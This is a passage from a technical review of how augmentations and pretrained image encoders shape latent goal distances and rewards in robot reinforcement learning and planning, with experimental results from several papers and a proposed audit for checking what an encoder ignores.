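The encoder also needed the critic's gradients. Without them, C-LAIfO failed even when the lighting differed only slightly. But C-LAIfO's critic can't restore a lost feature as CURL's can, because the reward it learns from depends on the same encodings.

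A theoretical guarantee in the paper has the same gap. If the true reward depends only on successive states and is never larger than R_max in size, the difference between the expert's expected return and the agent's is at most

2 · R_max / (1 − γ) · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two differ in the latent transitions they produce, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a TV of 0.01 limits the difference to 2. But the proof assumes that the encoding keeps everything the images reveal about the state. Suppose the expert always picks up a red ball, and colour changes have taught the encoder to ignore hue. An agent that picks up a blue ball in the same way could have a TV of zero and still fail the task every time.

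In a second set of experiments, Giammarino and colleagues added a sparse task reward to the learned one and trained a simulated robot hand. On opening a door, C-LAIfO scored 165 against LAIfO's 106 with changed lighting, and 160 against 96 with changed colours. It also did better at hammering with changed colours (178 against 103). The difference was small on hammering with changed lighting and on turning a pen. These agents also received the robot's own sensor readings, so they didn't depend entirely on the encoder.

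### Goals learned from time instead of altered images

An augmentation is not the only way to tell an encoder which images belong together. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use time. They pair an observation and action with an observation that the agent reached later, and contrast it with observations from random moments. One network encodes the observation s and action a, another encodes the goal image g, and the score is the dot product of the two:

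f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g)

With unlimited data and ideal training, the score becomes

f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g later | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g later | s, a) is the probability density of reaching g in the future, with sooner arrivals counting for more, and p(g) is how common g is overall. If one action makes the goal three times as likely as its overall frequency, it scores log 3, or 1.10. An action that makes it half as likely scores −0.69. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score.

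Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the exponential of this score is a Q-value multiplied by a factor that is the same for every action. The reward behind that Q-value is proportional to the probability of being at the goal on the next step, so the agent needs no separate distance reward.

On the bare table, this method has the information it needs to place the block correctly. The training images are unshifted, so the block's position in the frame corresponds to its position on the table. The score has to differ between actions that bring the block to the middle and actions that take it to the edge. The network could still ignore the block if the arm alone were enough to separate later images from random ones. In the arm matching task, though, the version by Zheng and colleagues gave a low value to the image with the block in the wrong place.

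Eysenbach and colleagues compared the method with a standard goal-reaching agent, both on its own and combined with DrQ, CURL or an autoencoder, on five tasks with image observations, such as pushing an object to a target. DrQ helped the standard agent on one of the pushing tasks and the autoencoder helped it on a reaching task, but the new method did better than every version on all five tasks without any augmentation. They note that augmentation might still improve it further.

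A test on altered scenes suggests that it could. They trained an agent to push a black object on a white table, then changed one thing at a time and made 100 attempts with each version. With a red object, the success rate went from 78% to 73%, a change within the uncertainty. With a yellow table, it fell to 0%. The table's colour is irrelevant to the task, but the encoder had not been trained to ignore it. Recolouring the training images might have prevented the failure, but it carries the risks described earlier when colour matters.

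### Crops that leave the critic alone

Zheng and colleagues added random crops to this method, along with a wider network, larger batches and other changes. They worked with recorded data only, where a policy can go wrong by choosing actions that the recordings don't cover. To discourage this, the policy's objective includes a term for imitating the recorded action a₀:

(1 − λ) · f(s, a, g) + λ · log π(a₀ | s, g)

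The imitation term overfit, so they added crops. With a probability of 0.5, the crops shift the observation and the goal image by up to 4 pixels. Their simulated images are 48 pixels wide, so the largest shift is 8% of the frame's width, compared with 5% in DrQ. On a table one metre wide, that would be 8.3 cm.

According to their list of settings, the crops apply only in the imitation term. The contrastive loss, which determines how close an observation is to the goal, trains on unaltered images. This may be why crops of that size did no visible harm. They regularise the policy without training the distance to treat a block 8 cm from its target as having arrived. The policy can still compare the block's two positions if the observation and the goal image shift together, but if they shift separately, the apparent gap between the positions can be off by up to 8 pixels.

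Removing the crops clearly lowered the success rate on the two tasks used for such comparisons. With all the changes, a real robot arm succeeded in six of ten attempts on each of two harder tasks, placing a spoon and pushing a can. The two other methods tested made no progress on either.

### Sparse rewards are easier to preserve

*Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) applies stronger alterations, moving each object and the gripper by its own transformation and changing the recorded actions to match. It proves that the stored reward remains correct. The task isn't complete in the original state, so the reward is 0 there, and it is also 0 in the altered state.

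This works because the reward is sparse, so nearly every state has the same reward. The designer only has to check that an alteration doesn't turn a failure into a success, for example by moving a block onto its target. With a distance reward, almost every state has a different value. If a block is 30 cm from its target and the alteration moves it 5 cm closer, a sparse reward stays at 0, but a reward equal to minus the distance in centimetres changes from −30 to −25. The designer then has to recompute the reward for the altered state, but a reward computed with an encoder that ignores shifts would stay the same.

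## Goals measured with pretrained image encoders

Training an encoder for a single task takes data and time, so many designers download one that other researchers have trained on millions of photographs or video clips, often for object recognition. The designers freeze its parameters and measure progress as the distance between the encodings of the current image and a goal image. Pretraining choices, including the augmentations, therefore help define the goal, although the people who made them didn't know the task.

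### Planning by distance in DINOv2 features

DINOv2 is an image encoder that Meta trained on 142 million images without labels. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner on top of it. They froze DINOv2 and used recorded trajectories to train a second network, called a world model, which predicts the next encoding from recent encodings and actions. The cost of a sequence of actions is

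C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted encoding after the last action and z_g is the encoding of the goal image. The planner draws many random sequences, keeps those with the lowest cost, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats. As *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out about planners of this kind, the latent distance alone decides how the sequences rank.

Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, list the augmentations used to train DINOv2. Training takes two large crops from each image, covering 32% to 100% of its area, and eight small ones, covering 5% to 32%, then rescales them to fixed sizes. It also randomly changes their colours, turns some grey, blurs some, mirrors some left to right, and solarises some (inverts their brightest pixels). *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training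 for Images* (2025), a review of this family of methods, says that such alterations are meant to make the encoder invariant to changes in "style".

Several of these augmentations would be risky for a robot. DINOv2's smallest crops keep 5% of the image area, compared with 71% for CURL's crops. Flips and colour changes have the risks described earlier.

But DINOv2 outputs one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch of 14×14 pixels, and the augmentations affect the two differently. One training loss pulls together the summary vectors of differently altered crops of the same image, which trains the encoder to ignore the alterations. The other loss trains the network to predict the vectors of hidden patches from the rest of the crop. The target comes from the same crop with the same alterations, so this loss doesn't train the encoder to ignore colour or orientation. The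 patch vectors may still pick up some invariance, because both outputs come from the same network.

DINO-WM uses the patch vectors. Zhou and colleagues also tried the summary vector and two other encoders: R3M, described below, and a ResNet trained to classify photographs. The table gives success rates over 50 pairs of starting states and goals.

| Encoding | Maze | Wall with a door | Robot arm reaching | Pushing a block (PushT) |
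|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch vectors | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINOv2 summary vector | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| R3M | 94% | 34% | 40% | 42% |
| ResNet | 98% | 12% | 6% | 20% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single vector for the whole image loses spatial detail. Their results are good evidence that an encoder trained with flips and tiny crops can still support precise positioning. The results don't show that the single vector did worse because of its invariance. The patch vectors also contain far more numbers, and each vector belongs to a fixed place in the image, which would help even without augmentation.

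### What a distance between patches rewards

An idealised example shows how a cost computed from patches behaves. Suppose a table one metre across fills the width of a frame 16 patches wide, so each patch covers 6.25 cm. The goal image shows a red block 4 patches wide and 4 high. Assume each patch vector records only whether the patch shows block or table, and that the squared distance between the block and table vectors is 1.

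If the block is one patch too far to the right, 4 patches show the table instead of the block and 4 show the block instead of the table, so the cost is 8. The cost is 16 at two patches and 32 at four, and it stays at 32 beyond that because the block no longer overlaps its target. The planner gets good guidance within 25 cm of the goal and none further away. Real patch vectors also carry information about the rest of the image, so the cost shouldn't be quite this flat.

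Approximate colour invariance then determines how much a colour error counts relative to a position error. If pretraining has left the vectors for red and blue block patches only 0.1 apart in squared distance, a blue block exactly in place has a total squared distance of 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 from the goal, while a red block one patch off has a distance of 8. The planner would choose the blue block, although the encoder can tell the colours apart.

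An object's size affects the cost in the same way. A misplaced robot arm that covers 40 patches can add as much as 80 to the cost, while a misplaced block that covers 2×2 patches can add at most 8. Even without augmentation, this could produce the arm matching problem described earlier, in which a robot matched the arm's position in the goal image but left the block where it was.

### Rewards from videos of people

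*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trains an encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities such as cooking and cleaning. The main loss, InfoNCE, makes the encodings of frames close together in time more similar than those of frames far apart or from different videos. A second loss trains the encoder to capture the things mentioned in a clip's written description, and a penalty keeps the encodings compact.

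The R3M paper describes only one augmentation, a random crop applied identically to every frame of a clip. Unlike DINOv2's training, R3M's doesn't reward the encoder for giving two different crops of an image the same summary vector. Cropping two frames identically preserves the movement between them, as in RAD's frame stacks. The crop therefore trains the encoder to keep the distance between two frames the same regardless of the camera's framing, and this invariance is harmless in most tasks.

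The crop also makes little difference to performance. When Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues removed it, the average success rate of robots imitating demonstrations fell from 62.4% to 60.4%, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4. Removing the language loss lowered the rate to 53.2%. If R3M ignores something a task needs, the descriptions are more likely to be the cause than the crop. Training on "putting the apple on the plate" encourages the encoder to represent the apple and the plate, but not where on the plate the apple lies.

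Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues used R3M as input to a policy and left its use as a reward to future work. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) took this up in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*. Their encoder, VIP, has the same architecture as R3M, trains on the same videos and uses the same kind of crop. With e for the encoder, o for the current observation, o′ for the next one and g for the goal image, the reward is

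r = ‖e(o) − e(g)‖ − ‖e(o′) − e(g)‖

The agent therefore earns a reward for getting closer to the goal and pays for moving away.

VIP's loss treats each clip as an attempt to reach its last frame, with a penalty of 1 for every step until then. It trains the encoder so that the latent distance between two frames matches the discounted number of steps between them. At VIP's discount factor of 0.98, frames 10 steps apart should be about 9.1 apart, and frames 50 steps apart about 31.8.

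The derivation of this loss assumes that different observations have different encodings. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues note that attaching the raw image to its encoding would guarantee this. Their reward doesn't include the raw image, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the distance the robot uses.

### A good encoder can be a bad reward

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues compared encoders as sources of reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, such as opening a door, with three camera positions each. A planner tried sequences of actions in the simulator and chose among them by distance to the goal image, measured with the encoder. With VIP, the planner succeeded in about 30% of runs in the easier setting, and in 44% when it could try more sequences per step. With the other encoders, including R3M, trying more sequences often made the results worse.

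They call it reward hacking when a stronger search finds more states that score well without completing the task. The same pattern should also appear when an encoder merges states, as in the bare-table example in the previous section. But augmentation can't explain the difference between VIP and R3M, because both use the same kind of crop. It also can't explain the poor results of the masked autoencoder in the comparison, because that encoder learns by rebuilding hidden parts of an image and needs little augmentation.

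When robots learned by imitation and the encoder only supplied the policy's input, R3M did slightly better than VIP, reaching 55.9% against 53.6%. R3M fell behind when the encoding also had to supply the reward. In a test on a real arm, the researchers first trained policies to imitate about 20 demonstrations per task, then repeated the training with more weight on the steps that the encoder gave a high reward. Each figure from this test is the success rate over ten attempts.

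| Task | VIP, plain imitation | VIP, weighted by reward | R3M, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

A policy can use information that barely affects the distance between two encoded images. Suppose the encodings differ by 0.2 in a number that represents the block's colour and by 5 in the numbers that represent the arm's pose. The total distance is √(25 + 0.04), or about 5.004, so the colour contributes almost nothing. A policy network can multiply the colour number by 25 and then use it as easily as the pose. An encoder's success as a policy's input is therefore weak evidence that its distances make a good reward.

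VIP's rewards also depend on the camera position. For 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, at least one position gave rewards that correlated strongly with the reward experts had designed for that task.

### Tasks that need what pretraining removed

Image recognition offers more direct evidence that inherited invariances matter. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an encoder trained to ignore colour can do badly on a later task such as telling red cars from yellow ones. Xiao, Wang and colleagues propose a network with several latent spaces, each invariant to all the augmentations except one. Joining these spaces into one encoding gave the best results across the tasks they tried. When colour matters to a robot's task, the designer could measure distance only in the space that still registers colour.

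An augmentation can also raise average accuracy while sharply lowering accuracy on a few classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) reports that Balestriero and colleagues found in 2022 that crops and colour changes can do this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) report accuracy losses of up to 20% for individual classes. They attribute much of the loss to overlap between classes, and they recovered 2.5% on the affected classes by adjusting the augmentation for each class. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) proposes a training method that narrows the gap between classes.

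Average accuracy can easily hide such losses. If an augmentation raises accuracy by 1.2 points in 99 classes and lowers it by 20 points in the hundredth, the average still rises by about 1 point. A designer who picks an encoder by its ImageNet score therefore learns little about whether it keeps the one distinction the robot's task needs.

It is also hard to guess which augmentation caused the damage. Moutakanni and colleagues retrained DINOv2 on ImageNet-22k, a larger set of photographs, with four versions of its augmentations. They trained simple classifiers on the frozen encodings to recognise traffic signs and company logos. To measure invariance, they compared the encodings of 16 altered copies of the same image by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

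| Alterations in pretraining | Similarity of altered copies | Traffic signs | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, chosen separately for each crop | 0.69 | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| All, but the same for every crop of an image | 0.64 | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| Crops with rescaling only | 0.58 | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| Crops without rescaling | 0.56 | 85.1% | 76.9% |

Removing the colour changes and flips lowered the traffic sign score from 80.3% to 76.3%, even though colour and orientation seem important for signs (a mirrored "turn left" sign becomes "turn right"). The score rose to 85.1% only when the researchers also removed the random rescaling. Rescaling stretches images as well as enlarging them, so it may make sign shapes harder to tell apart, but the experiment doesn't test that. The logo scores moved the other way, and the table gives no spread between runs.

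### How much invariance a large encoder really has

The first column of numbers in that table also counts against the worry about inherited invariance. DINOv2 is trained to ignore these alterations, yet the average similarity between altered copies of one image was only 0.69. It was still 0.56 when training included no colour changes or flips. The ideal encoder in the theorem on content and style would have removed the altered features completely. DINOv2 keeps much of the difference between the copies, though a similarity score can't show which part.

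The benefit of the invariance itself also shrinks with more data. In the second version in the table, all crops of an image share one set of colour changes, so training does not teach the encoder to ignore those changes. This version scored 1.3 points below the original on ImageNet when both trained on about 1 million images, and 0.4 points below when both trained on 142 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations mostly help by supplying more varied training images. This agrees with the regularisation explanation for random shifts, and means that makers of large encoders could drop many alterations with little loss in performance.

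Some newer encoders already use fewer augmentations. I-JEPA learns to predict the encodings of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and according to Moutakanni and colleagues, it uses only cropping and rescaling besides the hiding. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to more than a million hours of video, then freezes the encoder and trains a world model on less than 62 hours of robot video. Given goal images, the resulting model planned grasping and pick-and-place movements on real arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

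An encoder trained to predict hidden parts of a scene also learns to ignore some details. Assran and colleagues describe this training as a way to learn the predictable aspects of a scene, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A loose screw on a workbench could fall into either group, and a designer couldn't tell which from the list of augmentations.

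### Adapting a frozen encoder

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, started from a planner much like DINO-WM, with I-JEPA as its encoder. The planner's cost is the average squared difference between corresponding patch vectors. They tested it in simulation on DotWall, where a ball must pass through a doorway to reach the other room, and PointMaze, where a ball must go around an obstacle.

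They first placed the ball at every allowed position and measured the distance to a goal image, using both I-JEPA and DINOv2. Near the goal, the distance was often a useful guide, so both encoders capture where a small ball lies. Further away, the distance could be small even when the ball was just across the wall from the goal. The ball has to move away from the goal to reach the doorway, which increases the distance, so the planner often left the ball in the wrong room. I-JEPA was trained without flips or colour changes, so neither can have caused this problem.

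Their remedy is a small network, the adapter, which transforms the patch vectors just before the planner computes the distance. The encoder and the world model stay frozen. The planner first attempts the task from starting positions near the goal, where the raw distance works. If it succeeds, the images it passed through should on average show increasing progress. For an earlier image e and a later image l from the same successful attempt, with c for the adapted cost, the loss is

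max(0, m + c(l) − c(e))

where m is a margin. If m is 0.1, the earlier image costs 0.30 and the later one 0.35, the loss is 0.15. It falls to zero once the later image costs at least 0.1 less than the earlier one. After some rounds of training, the planner starts from further away with the improved cost.

| Test | Raw distance | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| DotWall, all cases | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
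| DotWall, goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| DotWall, goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| PointMaze | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

The adapter was not trained on the goals used in these tests. On DotWall layouts with the wall and doorway moved, the adapted cost ordered pairs of positions correctly 85.8% of the time, up from 71.9%. However, Zhou and colleagues reached 96% on a similar wall task with unadapted DINOv2 distances, so the size of the problem probably depends on the encoder, the world model and the starting positions.

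Two other papers support this. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) adds a small trained layer to frozen DINOv2 features so that movements follow straighter paths in latent space. With straighter paths, success rates were generally higher, and latent distance matched the minimum number of steps to the goal. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) reshapes the planning cost for a navigating robot and reports an orientation error 2.7 times lower than DINO-WM's with the same encoder. It also attributes the improvement to two changes to the world model and its training, so the new cost explains only part of it.

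An adapter can enlarge a difference that the encoder has kept but made small, such as the 0.2 for colour in the earlier example. Like every later part of the agent, it can't restore one that the encoder has dropped. The result on measured similarity suggests that large encoders shrink differences more often than they drop them, which favours adapters.

Fine-tuning, which continues to train the encoder on the robot's data, could in principle restore lost differences. But a world model that predicts the old encodings no longer fits the new ones, so the designer has to retrain it, and a small data set makes overfitting likely. In the closest test, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on the 20 or so demonstrations of each real task. The robot failed every attempt on all four tasks, and its movements almost always triggered the hardware's safety stop. Fine-tuning should do less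 badly because it starts from a much better encoder, but this result shows how little an encoder can learn from 20 demonstrations alone.

Both remedies also need a signal from outside the latent space that shows which differences matter. Mylonas and Spyropoulos get theirs from the simulator, which reports whether the ball has reached the goal. On a real robot, a designer might instead count an attempt as successful if its encoding comes close enough to the goal's. An attempt that ended with the wrong block in place could then count as a success, and the adapter would learn to rate every step towards that outcome as progress.

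## Checking what an encoder actually ignores

Designers choose augmentations based on what they want an encoder to ignore, but the trained encoder may ignore less or more than they intended. Similarity scores suggest that DINOv2 ignores less, while a contrastive loss can make an encoder ignore more, such as a small digit beside a large one. Designers have to measure what the trained network ignores.

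### Two images of the same state

*PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a measurement for world action models, which are robot policies that learn from demonstrations, without a reward. One network predicts the coming video frames, and a second produces the robot's movements using the video network's features at every layer. Zou and colleagues trained three versions of one such model, on unaltered recordings, on altered ones, and on altered ones with an extra loss. The alterations changed brightness and colour, added noise and blur, and slightly cropped or rotated the picture.

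To test the three versions, they replayed demonstrations in a simulator and saved its full state at five moments in each. They loaded each saved state into copies of the scene with different lighting, a different background or a moved camera, and checked that the robot's gripper was still in the same place. For noise and blur, they altered the original picture. Each pair of images therefore shows one state with two appearances. For every layer, they calculated

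sensitivity = d(h(o′), h(o)) / d(h(o₂), h(o))

where h(o) stands for the layer's features for the original image, o′ shows the same state with a different appearance, and o₂ shows a different state at least eight control steps away in the same demonstration. The distance d is relative to the size of the features. If new lighting changes the features by 0.06 and a different state changes them by 0.20, the sensitivity is 0.3. At a sensitivity of 1, the lighting changes the features as much as a change of state does.

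The table covers glass blur and new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions, all of which differed in kind from the training alterations. The sensitivities come from layer 8. Drift is the distance between the gripper positions the robot reaches when acting on each image of a pair. The success rate is an average over five kinds of visual change in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark that alters standard simulated robot tasks. Some of those changes resemble the training alterations.

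| Training | Sensitivity, video network | Sensitivity, action network | Drift | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | 0.755 | 0.486 | 16.4 mm | 69.6% |
| Altered recordings | 0.655 | 0.189 | 11.2 mm | 79.0% |
| Altered recordings and extra loss | 0.455 | 0.075 | 6.2 mm | 83.1% |

Augmentation alone lowered the action network's sensitivity by 61% but the video network's by only 13%. In the video network, it lowered sensitivity in the middle layers but raised it in layers 21 to 25 of 30.

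To test whether this affected the robot's movements, Zou and colleagues ran the model on an unaltered image but replaced its video features with those of the altered image, a few layers at a time. When they replaced the features in layers 21 to 25, the predicted movement still changed 84% as much in the version with augmentation as in the version without it. With the extra loss, it changed 35% as much.

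They attribute the rebound in the late layers to how the network is trained. Augmentation treats an altered recording and its original as separate examples, so no part of the loss compares their features. The video network also has to predict the altered frames, including their colours, which pushes it to keep information about their appearance. An agent like DrQ's doesn't predict video, so its encoder may not show the same rebound.

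Earlier results on image classifiers are mixed. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) reports that training with augmentation left a network's features no more invariant than the raw pixels. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) reports that augmentation made all but the first one or two layers more invariant. Both can be true, because the 2018 paper compared its network with one trained without augmentation, and a network can be more invariant than that one without being more invariant than raw pixels.

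PICA-WAM adds the missing comparison as an extra loss. A slowly updated copy of the model, similar to CURL's key encoder, processes the unaltered recording. A small added network converts the action network's layer 8 features for the altered recording, and training pushes the result to point in the same direction as the copy's layer 20 features. The loss applies only to the action network's features, because the video network needs the appearance for its predictions. The table shows that the video network still became less sensitive, because the action network reads the video network's features and training on the loss changes them too.

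Adding a loss that pairs different appearances of the same recording raised the success rate by 4.1 points over augmentation alone. A similar loss that gave both copies the same altered recording raised it by 2.3 points, so pairing different appearances accounts for only about 1.8 points. The table does not include the spread between runs. On a real robot, with a new tabletop, some new objects and coloured lights, the full method raised another model's success rate from 33.1% to 67.5% over 160 attempts.

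A loss like this also makes a designer's mistakes in choosing augmentations more damaging. Zou and colleagues limited hue changes to 0.04, or about 14 degrees if the unit is a full turn of the colour wheel. With the unlimited hue changes that made SmolVLA pick up the wrong ball, the same loss would push the action features to discard hue entirely.

### Different images with the same encoding

A low sensitivity can also be a bad sign. Two states from the same demonstration usually differ in the arm's pose. If a network encoded only the arm, its features would change a lot between the two states and hardly at all under new lighting. Its sensitivity would be close to zero, the best possible score, even though it ignored the block.

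This is the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues described, in which a network's output stays the same while the correct answer changes. They found examples with an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The classifier uses the first few numbers as its category scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first. For an ordinary network, they adjusted an image's pixels step by step until its scores nearly matched those of another image.

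They also trained a second classifier on the ignored numbers. On handwritten digits, it did better than the original classifier, so the network had kept the information without using it. A designer can run a similar test on an agent by training a small network to predict the block's position from the encoding. If the predictions are accurate, the encoder has kept the position, though it may still contribute almost nothing to a distance reward.

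Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a method that works on a chosen layer of almost any network. They adjusted random noise until the layer's features matched those for a photograph, and called the result a model metamer. They accepted a metamer only if its features matched the photograph's far more closely than the features of random pairs of pictures matched each other, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph.

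They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. For late layers, people did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The same happened with networks that were trained without labels to match altered copies of an image, as CURL is. Other networks tended to fail on the same metamers as people, which suggests that each network has invariances of its own.

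The results of such a search depend on the method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and found images that differed from the original much more than metamers did. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the encoder registers everything it should.

Metamers that look like noise matter little for a robot because its camera will not produce them. The dangerous metamers are images of the real objects in other arrangements. A designer with a simulator could search for these, for example by moving the block around the table to find the position furthest from the goal whose encoding is still close to the goal's.

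### An audit of both failures

Reducing one failure can increase the other. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to resist small, irrelevant changes to an image became more likely to miss changes that altered the correct answer. An audit of an encoder that supplies a distance reward should therefore cover both:

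1. List each augmentation with its strength, the variable it treats as irrelevant, and the reason for treating it that way.
2. Starting from the goal scene, change each of these variables alone and measure how far the encoding moves.
3. Do the same for each variable that the task depends on, changing it by just enough to turn success into failure.
4. Compare both sets of distances with the goal tolerance, which is the largest distance at which the designer counts the goal as reached.

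A list of augmentations should include their strength, because "hue change" can mean a shift of 14 degrees or a change to any colour. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) derives bounds on a model's error that depend on how far an augmentation can move an input. Weak augmentations do little to prevent overfitting, and strong ones make the training data less like the real data.

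The numbers in this example are invented. A tray holds a red block and a blue block, and a robot must put the red one within 2 cm of a marked spot. The goal photograph shows the red block on the spot and the blue one beside it. The designer sets the goal tolerance at 0.5 and lists two augmentations.

| Augmentation | Strength | Treated as irrelevant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Up to 4 pixels | Exact aim of the camera | The mount moves slightly between sessions |
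| Hue change | Any angle | Colour of the light | The room has both daylight and lamps |

The designer then changes one thing at a time in the goal scene and measures the distance from the goal's encoding.

| Change | Should count as the goal | Distance | Counts as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera aim off by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.20 | Yes |
| Lamps instead of daylight | Yes | 0.10 | Yes |
| Red block 3 cm from the spot | No | 0.90 | No |
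| Red and blue blocks swapped | No | 0.15 | Yes |

The shifts pass the check, since the encoder ignores a small error in the camera's aim but still detects a misplaced block. It probably detects the misplacement because the marked spot moves with the block in every shifted copy. The hue changes fail because they make the encoder ignore the lamps, as the designer intended, but also the difference between the right block and the wrong one.

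A different tolerance wouldn't fix this. It would have to be below 0.15 to reject the swapped blocks, but a finished job has a distance of 0.20 when the camera's aim is off by 4 pixels, so that job would count as a failure. A tolerance works only if every change that should count as the goal gives a smaller distance than every change that shouldn't.

Suppose the designer limits the hue changes to 15 degrees and retrains the encoder. The distance for the lamps rises to 0.25 and the distance for the swapped blocks rises to 1.10, while the other two stay the same. Any tolerance between 0.25 and 0.90 now separates the successes from the failures, so the original tolerance of 0.5 works.

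Lamps and a moved camera together might still exceed 0.5, so the designer should also test combinations. Stone and colleagues found that combined distractions hurt agents' performance more than one would expect from their separate effects.

The designer could also add the failed test to training. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) does this when fine-tuning vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning. One loss keeps the action probabilities the same when the background changes or irrelevant objects disappear, and another pushes them apart when the target object's position or orientation changes. In the example, the second loss would use scenes with the blocks swapped.

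If the encoder feeds a policy, the designer also has to measure the robot's behaviour, because a change in the features may not change what the robot does. *LIBERO-Plus* changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and the robot still performed the original action in nearly every case examined. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that changing the instruction altered a model's intermediate action predictions, but the robot mostly kept going for the original target. Both tests changed the instruction, not the image, but swapping a block in the image could also change the features without changing the robot's behaviour.

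### Which steps are established practice

The first step adapts the documentation template in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022). Designers use the template to record what a system optimises, how they measure the reward, any known cases of reward hacking, and any implementation details with a surprisingly strong effect on performance. It has no entry for augmentations, but they would fit under implementation details, or under reward measurement when the reward is a distance between encodings.

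Gilbert and colleagues also ask designers to name the events that should trigger a new review and to keep a log of changes. Both practices suit the audit because its results no longer hold once the encoder changes. An agent that trains its encoder while it learns would need a new audit after further training.

Researchers already vary irrelevant features one at a time. Stone and colleagues do this with camera position, colour and background, at graded strengths and with the physics unchanged. *It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) tests 16 single changes (four families at four strengths each) and six combinations. All are designed to preserve the state, the definition of success and the correct action, but the paper notes that the same level may not be equally difficult in different families.

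*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, also tests both kinds of change. Its decision invariance measure checks whether the robot keeps the correct action when the meaning of the instruction stays the same, and its decision sensitivity measure checks whether the robot changes its action when the task changes.

The rest of the audit is a proposal. None of these works lists augmentations by the variable each one treats as irrelevant, or checks whether a single goal tolerance can separate the two sets of distances. Nobody has tested whether the full procedure catches failures that ordinary success rates miss.

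### Invariances with other causes

A list of augmentations is an incomplete account of what an encoder ignores, because there is good evidence that the training objective, the data and the architecture also create invariances.

The training objective alone can teach an encoder to ignore the background. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder so that the distance between two encodings matched how much the two states differed in their rewards and in the states they led to. In a driving task, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day.

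Different objectives also produce different invariances on the same task. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares DQN, which learns Q-values, with PPO, which learns a policy directly. DQN's encodings became invariant to symmetries of the whole task, while PPO's became invariant to symmetries in the actions. In cart-pole, this would roughly mean that DQN tends to encode a pole leaning left similarly to its mirror image, which has the same value, while PPO tends to encode states similarly when the cart should be pushed the same way.

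Jacobsen and colleagues showed how training data affect what a network ignores. They added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that gave away the answer. The networks classified the training images without error, but when the researchers removed the pixel from the test images, an ordinary network misclassified 74% of them. It had come to ignore most of the digit's shape, even though the shape was fully visible during training.

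A pretrained component also brings its own invariances. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) trained world action models to predict the features of different pretrained encoders, and ran a paired test similar to Zou and colleagues'. Lighting and background affected some encoders' features more than others', and V-JEPA 2's features were the most stable under all seven changes.

Architecture and image size also affect what an encoder ignores. A designer can build invariance to rotation into the architecture, as with the flips in cart-pole. On the bare table from the earlier example, each pixel covers about 1.2 cm, so the encoder can barely detect a block that is 3 mm out of place, whatever the augmentations.

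The list can also overstate what the encoder ignores. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that augmentation made image classifiers more invariant to shifts mainly for images prepared the same way as the training images. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that rotation invariance learned from augmentation carried over only mildly to unfamiliar kinds of images.

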